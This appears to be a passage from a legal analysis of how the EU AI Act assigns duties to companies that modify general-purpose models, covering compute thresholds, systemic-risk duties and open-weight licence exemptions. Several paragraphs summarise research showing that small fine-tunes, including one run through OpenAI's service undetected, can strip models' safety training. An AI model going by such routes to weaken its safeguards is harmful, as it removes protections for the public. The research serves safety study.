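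The definition explains only part of the mismatch. Quantisation and pruning change the model itself but add very little to the count of training compute. Both usually make a model somewhat worse at its tasks, so they are unlikely to create new dangerous abilities, but a modifier could still weaken a safeguard by accident.

A provider can meet part of its Article 55 duties by filtering out dangerous inputs and outputs, and the Code lists such filters among the suitable measures. Under the definition by Sun and colleagues, these filters are normally part of the system rather than the model, so a company that runs the weights without them removes a safeguard without modifying the model.

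Developers' documents do not make the boundary clearer. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues support an earlier proposal that each provider should define in its documentation what belongs to its model. This would help downstream companies but also give the provider some control over which changes count as modifications.

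### How much a little training can change

Low-compute training can increase risk by improving a model's abilities or by weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues review the evidence for both, most of which dates from 2023 and 2024 and so covers models that have long since been surpassed.

The main source on abilities is a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, who compared techniques for improving a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and scaffolding. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more compute the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

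Applied to the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, a fivefold gain would be striking. After the modification, the model would perform on the benchmark like a similar one trained with

5 × 6.3 × 10^24 = 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is well above the systemic-risk threshold, although the original model was below it. The modifier might have used less than 1% of the original compute. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since a gain on one benchmark does not make the whole model as capable as a larger one. It still shows that a measure of effort can be a poor guide to effect.

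Distillation makes the difference larger. Suppose a firm has a model with 500 billion parameters write a billion tokens of worked solutions, and fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on them:

generation: 2 × (500 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 10^21 FLOP

training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Even if both figures counted, the firm would have used about 0.02% of the original compute. The compute used to train the larger model does not count, although the quality of the solutions comes from that training. Hacker and Holweg warn that progress in distillation and reinforcement learning may soon make high compute thresholds obsolete, and cite the Chinese DeepSeek models as a sign. They suggest presuming that a model distilled from one above a threshold has the same capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption may go too far for a student model trained on a single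 subject, but it would give the firm a reason to check the model's capabilities.

The evidence on safeguards is more worrying. Several research groups have shown that a small, cheap fine-tune can undo a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact. In a 2024 study, Halawi and colleagues did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and the service's checks did not catch it. A developer that controls the weights is therefore better placed to notice a harmful fine-tune, but may still miss it.

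Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary, harmless datasets can have this effect, both in open models and in those available through an API. The Lyon firm could therefore make its model more likely to answer dangerous questions by training it on insurance contracts. The firm might never find out, because it would have no reason to test an insurance model with questions about weapons.

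There are few confirmed cases of harm, however. Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce" and suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm. News reports rarely mention whether someone had modified the model involved. The laboratory results show what small modifications can do, but not how often anyone has used them to cause serious harm.

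### Measuring the change in behaviour

If compute is a poor guide to a modification's effect, regulators could measure the effect directly, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study belongs to a series that informed the Guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025), so the AI Office had this alternative to compute available.

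Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators score the original and the modified model in four broad areas of ability, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and add up the differences:

distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

The modified model counts as new if the distance exceeds a limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers. They chose a sum because it suits a series of modifications. Suppose one company raises a model's reasoning score by one level and the next raises its comprehension score by the same amount. The sum gives a total distance of 2, whereas counting only the largest single change would give 1 and miss the accumulation. Using a sum would help with successive modifications by different companies, which the Guidelines do not add together, although somebody would still have to decide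 which company becomes the provider.

A second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.6, the similarity is 0.5. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would. The score depends heavily on the questions, so evaluators could choose questions about a particular field.

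Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. This focus on breadth is a serious weakness for systemic risk because, by their own account, a profile would not mark a model as new if it had only improved at a few specific tasks, which could include writing attack code. A profile also misses a model whose capabilities are unchanged but which no longer refuses harmful requests. The researchers recognise that a model's tendencies, and with them its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave the details to future work. As it stands, their preferred test could miss some of the modifications that are most dangerous and need the least compute, just as the compute criterion does.

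### Other rules for modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare many criteria for deciding which modifiers have duties, along with approaches that would give modifiers no new duties. The table shows the main options and their assessment of each.

| Option | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure; tends to reach companies with more resources | Misses cheap changes; a modifier can stop just below the limit |
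| Gain in capability | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Requires evaluation of the modified model; known only afterwards |
| Increase in inference cost | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Fits only some techniques; known only afterwards |
| Type of modification, such as changes to safety features | Easy to measure; a fairly good proxy for some risks | Ignores the extent of the change; new techniques can make the list outdated |
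| Type of training data | Targets riskier fine-tuning | Hard to separate dangerous data from, say, general biology |
| Size of the modifier | Easy to measure; targets those with the most resources | Poor proxy for risk |
| Release for open-ended use | May predict how likely harm is | Misses risky models released in other ways |
| Duties only for the original developer | Keeps the law narrow; builds on existing practice | The regulator may be unable to act against a modifier; often impractical for open weights |
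| Voluntary guidance | Needs no new law; can test rules before they bind | Gives weak incentives |

An inference-cost criterion could cover some of the scaffolding that a training-compute threshold misses. An agent that runs for 50 million tokens costs far more than a chatbot answering one question. But inference gets cheaper every year, and a company can spend a lot on inference for harmless tasks.

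Classifying modifications by type requires constant judgement. As Sun and colleagues describe it, Hacker and Holweg treat document search, system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and attempts to bypass safeguards as substantial. Sun and colleagues object that someone still has to decide which fine-tuning is minor. The size of the modifier is easier to establish but of little use to a regulator, since two people can remove a model's safeguards as thoroughly as a large company can.

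The case for placing all duties on original developers is stronger. They could limit fine-tuning, vet customers, monitor for signs of weakened safeguards, and specify in their licences which modifications are not allowed. Many already do some of this. Williams and colleagues expect that such rules will be necessary, but they warn that a developer facing penalties might ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that it could not do itself. The Guidelines partly prevent this, because they treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own.

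Two proposals combine several criteria. One, by Williams and colleagues, would impose duties on a modifier only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier has either knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards or has other reasons to believe the risk may have become unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better results on dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of compute. The modifier would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk had not risen too far or that new safeguards controlled it. Williams and colleagues suggest that the compute threshold could start "very high", for instance at 10% of the threshold for the original model. In the EU, that would be 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk, less than a third of the Commission's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24.

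This proposal would cover an organisation that deliberately makes a safe model dangerous with a few hours of training, but not the Lyon firm if it had weakened the safeguards unknowingly. That seems fair to the firm, but it leaves the original developer responsible for accidental changes it may not be able to see. Williams and colleagues also want regulators to investigate whether modified models have caused harm before imposing any such duties.

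Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a modification introduces or increases risks. They would also have the original developer test the base model with standard benchmarks, and the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If something went wrong, the parties could run the same input through the unmodified model to find the source of the fault. This would work well for many ordinary errors. It would be less conclusive for a lost safeguard, because the unmodified model would refuse the request. That would suggest the modifier was at fault, even if the original developer had known how easily fine-tuning could remove the refusal.

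### The case for keeping compute

The European Commission explains why it uses compute in the Guidelines' section on what counts as a general-purpose model, and refers back to that explanation when it discusses the criterion for modifiers. It argues that the conditions should be simple because many companies have to check whether they are providers. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable approach for now.

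This simplicity helps small firms a great deal. The Lyon firm can compare its number of training tokens with the developer's in a minute. Under a capability test, it would have to evaluate two models in several areas, and it could not know the result until it had paid for the training. Testing hundreds of thousands of modified models would be expensive, and nearly all of the tests would probably reveal nothing of concern. Hacker and Holweg call compute thresholds crude but accept that the alternatives are too.

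Critics also object that companies can game the threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies what it calls "avoision", conduct that complies with the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that making an AI system or model comply with the Act can cost up to €400,000, which gives companies a reason to look for ways to avoid its obligations. A modifier could stop training at 32% of the original compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier could also publish the synthetic data it has generated, since the Guidelines do not count compute spent on publicly accessible data. A firm that had spent 20% of the original compute on generating data could then subtract the whole 20% from its total.

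Deliberately staying just below the one-third threshold is probably a smaller problem in practice than removing a model's safeguards, which takes only a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Only a company that trains on an enormous scale has any reason to stay just below a third, and the AI Office could still examine its model under the general test.

Compute is also a better criterion for some duties than for others. It suits Article 53 fairly well, since a modifier that has trained on more data generally has more to document. It suits Article 55 much less, because a modifier can greatly increase systemic risk with very little training. The Commission could therefore keep the one-third criterion for documentation and copyright, and add a second for models with systemic risk, based on whether the modifier has knowingly weakened the safeguards. Most modifiers could check this with almost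 no effort. The change would not require an amendment to the Act, as long as the Court of Justice accepted the interpretation. The Commission has already said it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies can apply easily, possibly including benchmarks.

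## The duties of a modifier who becomes a provider

A company that further trains someone else's model with enough compute, normally more than a third of the compute used to train the original, becomes the provider of the modified model. The original developer remains responsible for the original. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the April draft of the Guidelines, gave an example in which each company was the provider of its own version. The modifier's duties depend mainly on whether the original model has systemic risk.

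### Modifying an ordinary model

Suppose a company in Toronto trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on another 6 trillion tokens in African and Asian languages and offers it in Europe. The extra training uses 40% as much compute as the original training. The combined total, 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the systemic-risk threshold.

Recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification, and in the Guidelines the European Commission applies this limit to each item in Article 53. The Toronto company has to document its own training run, both for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the 6 trillion new tokens, not the 15 trillion that the developer used.

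It is less clear which test results the company has to document. Training on this scale will probably change the model's scores in mathematics and coding as well as in the new languages. If the company reported only the language scores, its customers would have outdated figures for everything else. The safest course is to rerun the developer's published tests and report the new results, which still count as information about the modification.

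Because the company is outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative there before releasing the model, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

The Guidelines concern only the AI Act. If the developer trained the original model on pirated books, the Toronto company does not have to account for them in its copyright policy, but it could still face a claim under copyright law.

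### Modifying a model with systemic risk

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must therefore notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties as well as those in Article 53.

Some summaries of these duties don't treat models with systemic risk separately. The European Commission's general FAQ lists the duties for significant modifications as documenting the changes and the new training data, with no exception for these models. CMS also describes a modifier's duties as limited to the modification, without distinguishing models with systemic risk. Orrick distinguishes the two cases and lists both the notification and Article 55.

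The notification must include the amount of compute that triggered it, to two significant figures, and explain how it was estimated. A company that uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would report 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 37.5% of the original training compute. Because companies usually reserve computing power in advance, the two-week notification period will often begin before training.

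The Guidelines do not specify when the modifier's Article 55 duties begin. For an original provider, the model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, but in the modifier's case another company carried out that run, perhaps years earlier. The start of the modifier's own training seems the most sensible equivalent.

The presumption usually follows from the Act. A modifier that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them, so if the original model is above 10^25 FLOP, the modified model is too. The exception is a smaller model that the Commission has designated. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a designated model trained with 6 × 10^24, the total is 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The presumption then comes only from the Guidelines, and the modifier would have a better chance of overturning it in court.

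### Could Recital 109 limit the Article 55 duties?

A modifier could argue that it only has to deal with the risk it has added. Recital 109 refers to "the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models" without excluding Article 55. The Commission's reason for imposing Article 55 on modifiers also supports this reading, because that reason concerns the change in systemic risk that the original provider could not foresee.

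On the other hand, the recital's only example is documentation. The Commission spells out the limit for Article 53 but not for Article 55. A recital also cannot override an article, and Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, not the latest change to it.

The limit would also be hard to apply to some duties. Someone who steals the modified weights gets all the model's abilities, so the modifier cannot protect only its own contribution. When the model helps with a cyberattack, the modifier may not be able to tell whether the ability came from the original training or from its own. Only risk assessment can be partly divided. A company that has taught a model new languages has good reason to look closely at manipulation in those languages and could spend less time on biological weapons.

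Most likely, the modifier has to cover the whole model but can concentrate on what has changed. For the rest, it could reuse the original provider's assessments where they are still appropriate, but only if it has access to them.

### Contesting the presumption

Under the Guidelines, a large modification of a systemic-risk model requires the modifier to notify the Commission under Article 52(1). With that notification, the modifier may submit arguments against classifying its model as posing systemic risk. It has to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones.

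A modifier will find it easiest to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities when the original model is old. The European Commission does not define these capabilities by a fixed level, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may be well behind by 2027, even after a large modification. A modifier could also show that its training has made the model much narrower. Like any other provider, it cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case.

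The Article 55 duties continue to apply while the modifier contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the modifier's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the modifier. The modifier must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the modifier a draft decision to respond to.

The modifier also needs evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission strongly advises providers to include any information that bears on them, such as the model's architecture, the number of training examples, and how they selected the data and trained the model. For a modified model, much of this information concerns the original provider's work.

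### Information that only the original provider has

The table shows who receives the main facts about an original model with systemic risk. It combines the European Commission's FAQ with the Code's rules on Model Reports and external evaluation.

| Information about the original model | Who normally receives it |
|---|---|
| Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats | Companies that build the model into AI systems |
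| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it | The same companies; the public gets a summary |
| Training compute | The AI Office |
| Results of risk evaluations | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| How the safeguards work and how well they resist attacks | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Versions with few or no safeguards | External evaluators, in some cases |

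The law firm Freshfields explains that the documentation for companies that build AI systems must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. This helps them design a product, but it is much less than a systemic risk assessment. A modifier that only trains the model and passes it on has a weaker claim even to this documentation, and it may also be unable to use the Article 89 complaint procedure, which is for downstream providers.

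The AI Office may already have most of the information the modifier needs in the original provider's Model Report. But the office has to keep that information confidential, so it could ask the modifier for facts it already has.

A contract is therefore the main way to get the rest. Orrick suggests model licensing terms, but they mostly protect the original provider and are meant for modifications that do not create a new model. The licensee would report its modifications, supply documentation, allow audits, pay for updated disclosures, and cover fines that result from its own breach. These terms help the original provider because the Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider anything.

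A modifier that expects to become a provider needs information to flow the other way. It should ask for:

- evaluation results, with enough detail to repeat the tests;
- known weaknesses of the safeguards, and the training that produced them;
- a version without refusals for its own testing;
- prompt notice of serious incidents and of any change in the original provider's risk assessment.

The original provider may have good reasons to refuse some of this. Detailed results on biological weapons could be dangerous if they leaked, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could be even more dangerous. The two companies may also compete. As a compromise, the original provider could run the sensitive tests on the modified model and share only the results.

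Orrick also suggests a licence clause that makes anyone who releases a modified model under their own name its provider. Such a clause can settle who pays for what, but it does not bind the AI Office.

The Code's relief for small firms does little to solve this problem, because it shortens the Model Report but not the assessments behind it. Some modifiers could well be small. A modification using 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute for the larger model above, would take about 7.5 million chip-hours under the earlier assumptions. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, it would cost €15 million. A well-funded start-up with thirty employees could afford that but might not have the staff to evaluate the model.

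### Using the original as a safe reference model

A modifier could save work by showing that its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, the original. The Code's description of a safe reference model does not rule out using another company's model. But the modifier would have to know the original well, which probably requires the information in the list above.

The original model must also qualify, and a newer model can qualify only if it has a Model Report. A developer that has not signed the Code may never have written one.

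Even then, the modified model may fail the benchmark comparison, because most companies that train at this scale want a more capable model. The Commission also expects a modification above the one-third threshold to result in "significantly different systemic risk", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that little has changed. The modifier could reply that the risk is different because it is lower, for instance if the modification removed dangerous knowledge from the model.

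A modifier is more likely to succeed for some risks than for all of them, because each risk is compared separately. The company that added new languages might pass the comparison for biological weapons and fail the one for manipulation. It would still need the original provider to tell it if the original model lost its status as a reference, because the six months for replacing that model would then begin.

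### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, changed other parts of Article 111 but not this deadline. Mayer Brown gives the same date in its July 2026 update. The European Commission's page dates the Guidelines to 18 July 2025, although Mayer Brown's update dates them to 2026, which could suggest that the Commission has issued new ones.

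The longer deadline also seems to cover later versions of a model from its original provider. The Guidelines apply it to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and they treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. If the Californian developer released a model in January 2025 and a much improved version of it in June 2026, it would have until August 2027 for both. Under the April draft, a large enough change by the original provider could have created a distinct model, which would presumably have had to comply at once.

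A modifier probably cannot share the period if it becomes a provider and first releases its version after 2 August 2025. The lifecycle rule covers only work by the original provider or on its behalf, and the modified model is a new model with its own release date. The Guidelines do not discuss this case, so the question is unsettled. A modifier could reasonably complain that it is unfair to apply stricter timing to its version than to an equally large update by the original provider, but that is not a strong argument about what the current text means.

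If this reading is correct, a company that modified an older model in 2026 had to comply immediately, while the original provider may not have to finish its own documentation until August 2027. Under Recital 109, the modifier is supposed to add to existing documentation, but there may be none yet. The modifier can still describe its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier may have to carry out a full assessment before the original provider has done so.

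A modifier who does not become a provider has no duties under Chapter V and therefore no deadline. If the original provider is responsible for the modified version, that provider's own deadline presumably applies.

### Article 25: changes to AI systems

A separate rule determines who is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and training compute plays no part in it. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an unofficial copy of the Act, shows that the rule covers distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party. Such a party becomes the provider if it:

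- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it with new data to assess employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably substantial.

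CERRE considers several smaller changes harder to classify, including using the system for all job openings, retraining it on the past year's applications, and lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist. Classification depends largely on what the first assessment covered, so a vendor that describes its system broadly at the start leaves its customers more room to change it later. General-purpose systems normally have no such assessment to compare a change with.

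A new provider under Article 25 now has better access to information than someone who modifies a model. In the Omnibus, the European Union kept the rule that the initial provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. That help now explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. National authorities can impose fines for breaches. But the initial provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

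Many providers will probably exclude high-risk uses. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude such uses. A provider that excludes them therefore avoids both the high-risk rules and the duty to help.

### Example: a model fine-tuned for recruitment

A company in Warsaw fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100,000 past job applications and the recruiters' decisions about them. With about 1,000 tokens per application and two passes through the data, it trains on 200 million tokens:

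6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^8) = 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 0.0013% of the original compute, or two days on a single chip. The company is almost certainly not the provider of a general-purpose model, so Articles 53 and 55 do not apply to it.

It then sells a tool that uses the model to score applicants and produce a shortlist. Recruitment is a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act. The company developed the tool and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider of a high-risk system even without Article 25. It would still be the provider if it had trained nothing. CERRE describes a company that sends CVs and a prompt to a general-purpose system through an API and gets back a ranked list. That company becomes a provider under Article 25 because it has changed the system's purpose.

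Whether a tool is high-risk depends far more on its function than on how the company trained the model. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Mayer Brown summarises them, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision, but a tool that finds discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not. A tool that writes job descriptions may be exempt if a person chooses the required qualifications, but not if the tool does.

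An employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant is harder to classify when some recruiters use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE is less certain about such cases than Hacker and Holweg, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of AI into providers.

The rules for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

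If the Warsaw company releases its tool before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once it significantly changes the design. Under the Omnibus, this exemption also covers copies sold later, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption has no general end date, unlike the extra time for older models, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The company could lose the exemption by replacing the underlying model with a newer one, which can noticeably change how the tool ranks people. CERRE considers it unsettled whether a similar replacement meets the test for substantial modification. *Article 96*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on that test and on Article 25, but they were still in preparation in June 2026.

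## Open-weight models: exemptions, licences and who owes what

The AI Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, but this exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk. Several popular open-weight models have licences that do not qualify for the exemption.

### Which duties fall away

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, exempts qualifying open releases from two of the article's four duties. Their developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build the model into AI systems. Under paragraph 6 of *Article 54*, those outside the Union also do not have to appoint a representative there.

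An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. In the Guidelines, the European Commission explains that the documentation duties are lifted because anyone who can download the weights and read about the architecture already has much of what the documentation would contain. But the weights reveal little about the training data, or about whether the developer respected authors' opt-outs from data mining. An exempt developer must also cooperate with the Commission, so it may have to answer questions about a model for which it never prepared documentation.

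None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* states that transparency and an open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt such a model's provider. The provider must therefore supply the documentation, appoint the representative and meet the Article 55 duties.

The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, but it is narrow. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a Linux Foundation Europe guide, that the exemption does not cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems or those with transparency duties, such as chatbots. That leaves systems like spam filters, which have almost no duties anyway.

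### The conditions

The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these four rights is missing, the European Commission does not consider the licence free and open-source. It interprets the rights as follows:

- Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model for free. The developer may verify users for safety reasons but may not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.
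- Use means that the developer will not charge for using the model or restrict its use through intellectual property rights.
- Modification means that anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- Redistribution means that people can pass on the model and their own versions of it. The licence may require them to credit the author or to keep the same terms.

A licence does not qualify if it limits use to non-commercial or research purposes, bans redistribution, imposes restrictions starting at a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

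The developer may restrict uses in the licence that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. The Commission gives no examples, but a ban on designing biological weapons with the model would almost certainly qualify. A ban on all medical use would probably be too broad to qualify because it would block a lot of harmless work, and a ban on use by competitors has nothing to do with safety.

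The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its 2025 letter to the Commission, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, describes the exemption as covering licences "without restrictions on user or use case". A licence with safety terms could therefore be open-source under the AI Act but not by that description.

The developer also may not monetise the model. The European Commission counts several indirect forms of payment as monetisation, such as licences that are free for academics but not for companies, support contracts that users have to buy, and hosting the model only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. Developers can still sell optional services, such as API access to a model whose weights they have published.

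Recital 103 of the AI Act is stricter than the Commission's Guidelines on technical support and more lenient on personal data. It lists technical support as a form of monetisation without an exception for optional support, so a developer that sells optional support is relying on the Commission's interpretation. But it lets the developer collect personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, whereas the Guidelines accept only security. Neither text counts transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, as monetisation.

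Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to integrate it. Uploading the weights with a one-line description does not meet this condition, even under a permissive licence.

### How current licences fare

Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026) collects licences that look open but contain unusual restrictions. Two models the French company Mistral released on the same day in December 2025 show how much one clause can matter.

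Mistral released Devstral Small 2, a coding model with 24 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard software licence passes the test because it allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, mainly on condition that people keep the notices and mark their changes. The model is also very unlikely to have systemic risk, since it would need about 69 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. If Mistral has published adequate usage information, it does not owe the documentation.

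Mistral releases the larger Devstral 2 under what it calls a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence is as permissive as Apache 2.0, but the modified version withholds all rights from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. It therefore doesn't meet the Act's requirement that a licence give everyone the same rights. The restriction also covers versions made by third parties.

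Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence, from July 2026, fails for a similar reason. It grants very broad rights, including the right to fine-tune and sell copies. But a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. The Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* post calls this threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. A higher threshold would probably fail too, since the Commission objects to requiring a separate commercial licence for a specific kind of business, not to the amount.

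Moonshot must therefore provide the documentation and, as a Chinese company, appoint a representative in the EU. It may have many more duties if training Kimi K3 took more than 10^25 FLOP, because the Act would then presume systemic risk and the licence would make no difference to Moonshot's duties. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but models this large usually use only a small part of them for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the model would pass that threshold by using more than 83 billion parameters per token, about 3% of the total.

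The licence for the earlier Kimi K2.5 probably qualifies, though it is a borderline case. It requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. A condition based on user numbers resembles one of the disqualifying terms, but a large company can meet this one without asking for permission, and the Commission accepts conditions that ensure attribution.

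The clause is also vague. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Duan (2025) asks whether it would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained their own model on that data. If it did, the clause would be hard to defend as mere attribution. Duan also asks how to count monthly users when the licence allows sublicensing.

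Other licences are easier to classify. According to BestHub, an industry site, the MiniMax M2.7 licence is free only for non-commercial purposes and requires written permission for everything else, so it clearly fails the licence test. In July 2025, Willison wrote that all of that month's new Qwen models, from Alibaba, had Apache 2.0 licences and those from Z.ai had the MIT licence. These pass the test, but any of these models with systemic risk would still get no exemption.

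### When the developer excludes the EU

Some developers try to avoid the Act by excluding their models from the EU market. Under the Guidelines, the exclusion must be clear and must cover distribution, use and integration into systems meant for that market. Otherwise the developer remains the provider, even if it supplied the model only outside the EU. If the exclusion is valid, whoever builds the model into a system sold in the EU becomes the model's provider, even without modifying it, as the Munich company would in the opening example.

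This leaves a company that has changed nothing worse off than the modifier of an ordinary model, which can limit its duties to its own changes. The company would have to describe a training process it never saw and summarise data it does not have. It cannot use the open-source exemption either, since a licence that shuts out Europeans does not give everyone access. Few companies could comply, so in practice the rule works more like a ban on using the model in Europe than a transfer of duties.

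Two real clauses differ in what they exclude.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* withholds the rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction does not apply to end users of a product that contains such a model. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta attributed the restriction to "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act.

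Meta's clause excludes European people and companies, but it doesn't stop others from selling products built on Llama 4 in Europe. A company in Ohio, for example, could build an app with the model and sell it to customers in Madrid. Meta has therefore not ruled out integration into systems intended for Europe, and the AI Office could reasonably treat Meta as the provider. The clause mainly hurts European developers, who lose access to the model, and it doesn't clearly relieve Meta of its duties.

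Tencent (2025) instead excludes places in its licence for the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0. The licence states that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it grants rights only elsewhere. The Ohio company could not rely on it when supplying its app in Madrid. This territorial exclusion is much closer to what the Commission requires. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry lists a text model, Hunyuan-7B, under a Tencent licence of the same name, but versions can differ, so a company should check the copy that came with its model.

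Even Tencent's clause may not be enough to keep its model off the EU market. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, and people in Europe can download the weights. Tencent could reply that it gave no one in Europe permission to use them, but the AI Office might expect a developer that wants to stay out of Europe to block downloads from there too. The Guidelines call for a clear exclusion but do not specify whether the licence text alone is sufficient.

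The clause can also be lost when someone shares a fine-tuned copy. Suppose a hobbyist in Brazil slightly changes a model that its developer has excluded from the EU, then uploads the result without the original licence. A company in Munich builds the copy into a product. By the logic of the Guidelines, the Munich company would be the provider, because the developer has excluded the EU and the hobbyist's change is too small to make the hobbyist a provider. The company might not know that any restriction existed. Anyone building on a modified model should therefore trace it back to the original and read that licence as well.

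### One chain from end to end

In the following example, the Californian developer (A) publishes the weights of its 70-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. The Lyon firm (B) fine-tunes them on insurance documents and publishes its own version under the same licence. The Munich company (C) downloads B's version and builds it into a program that handles claims. The table shows what each party owes, assuming that both releases meet all the conditions for the exemption and that A has not excluded the EU.

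| Situation | A, original developer | B, modifier | C, product builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model; B uses less than a third of the original compute | Copyright policy; training summary | Normally nothing under Chapter V | Rules for AI systems |
| Model with systemic risk; B uses less than a third | All of Article 53; notification; Article 55; representative if outside the EU | Normally nothing under Chapter V | Rules for AI systems |
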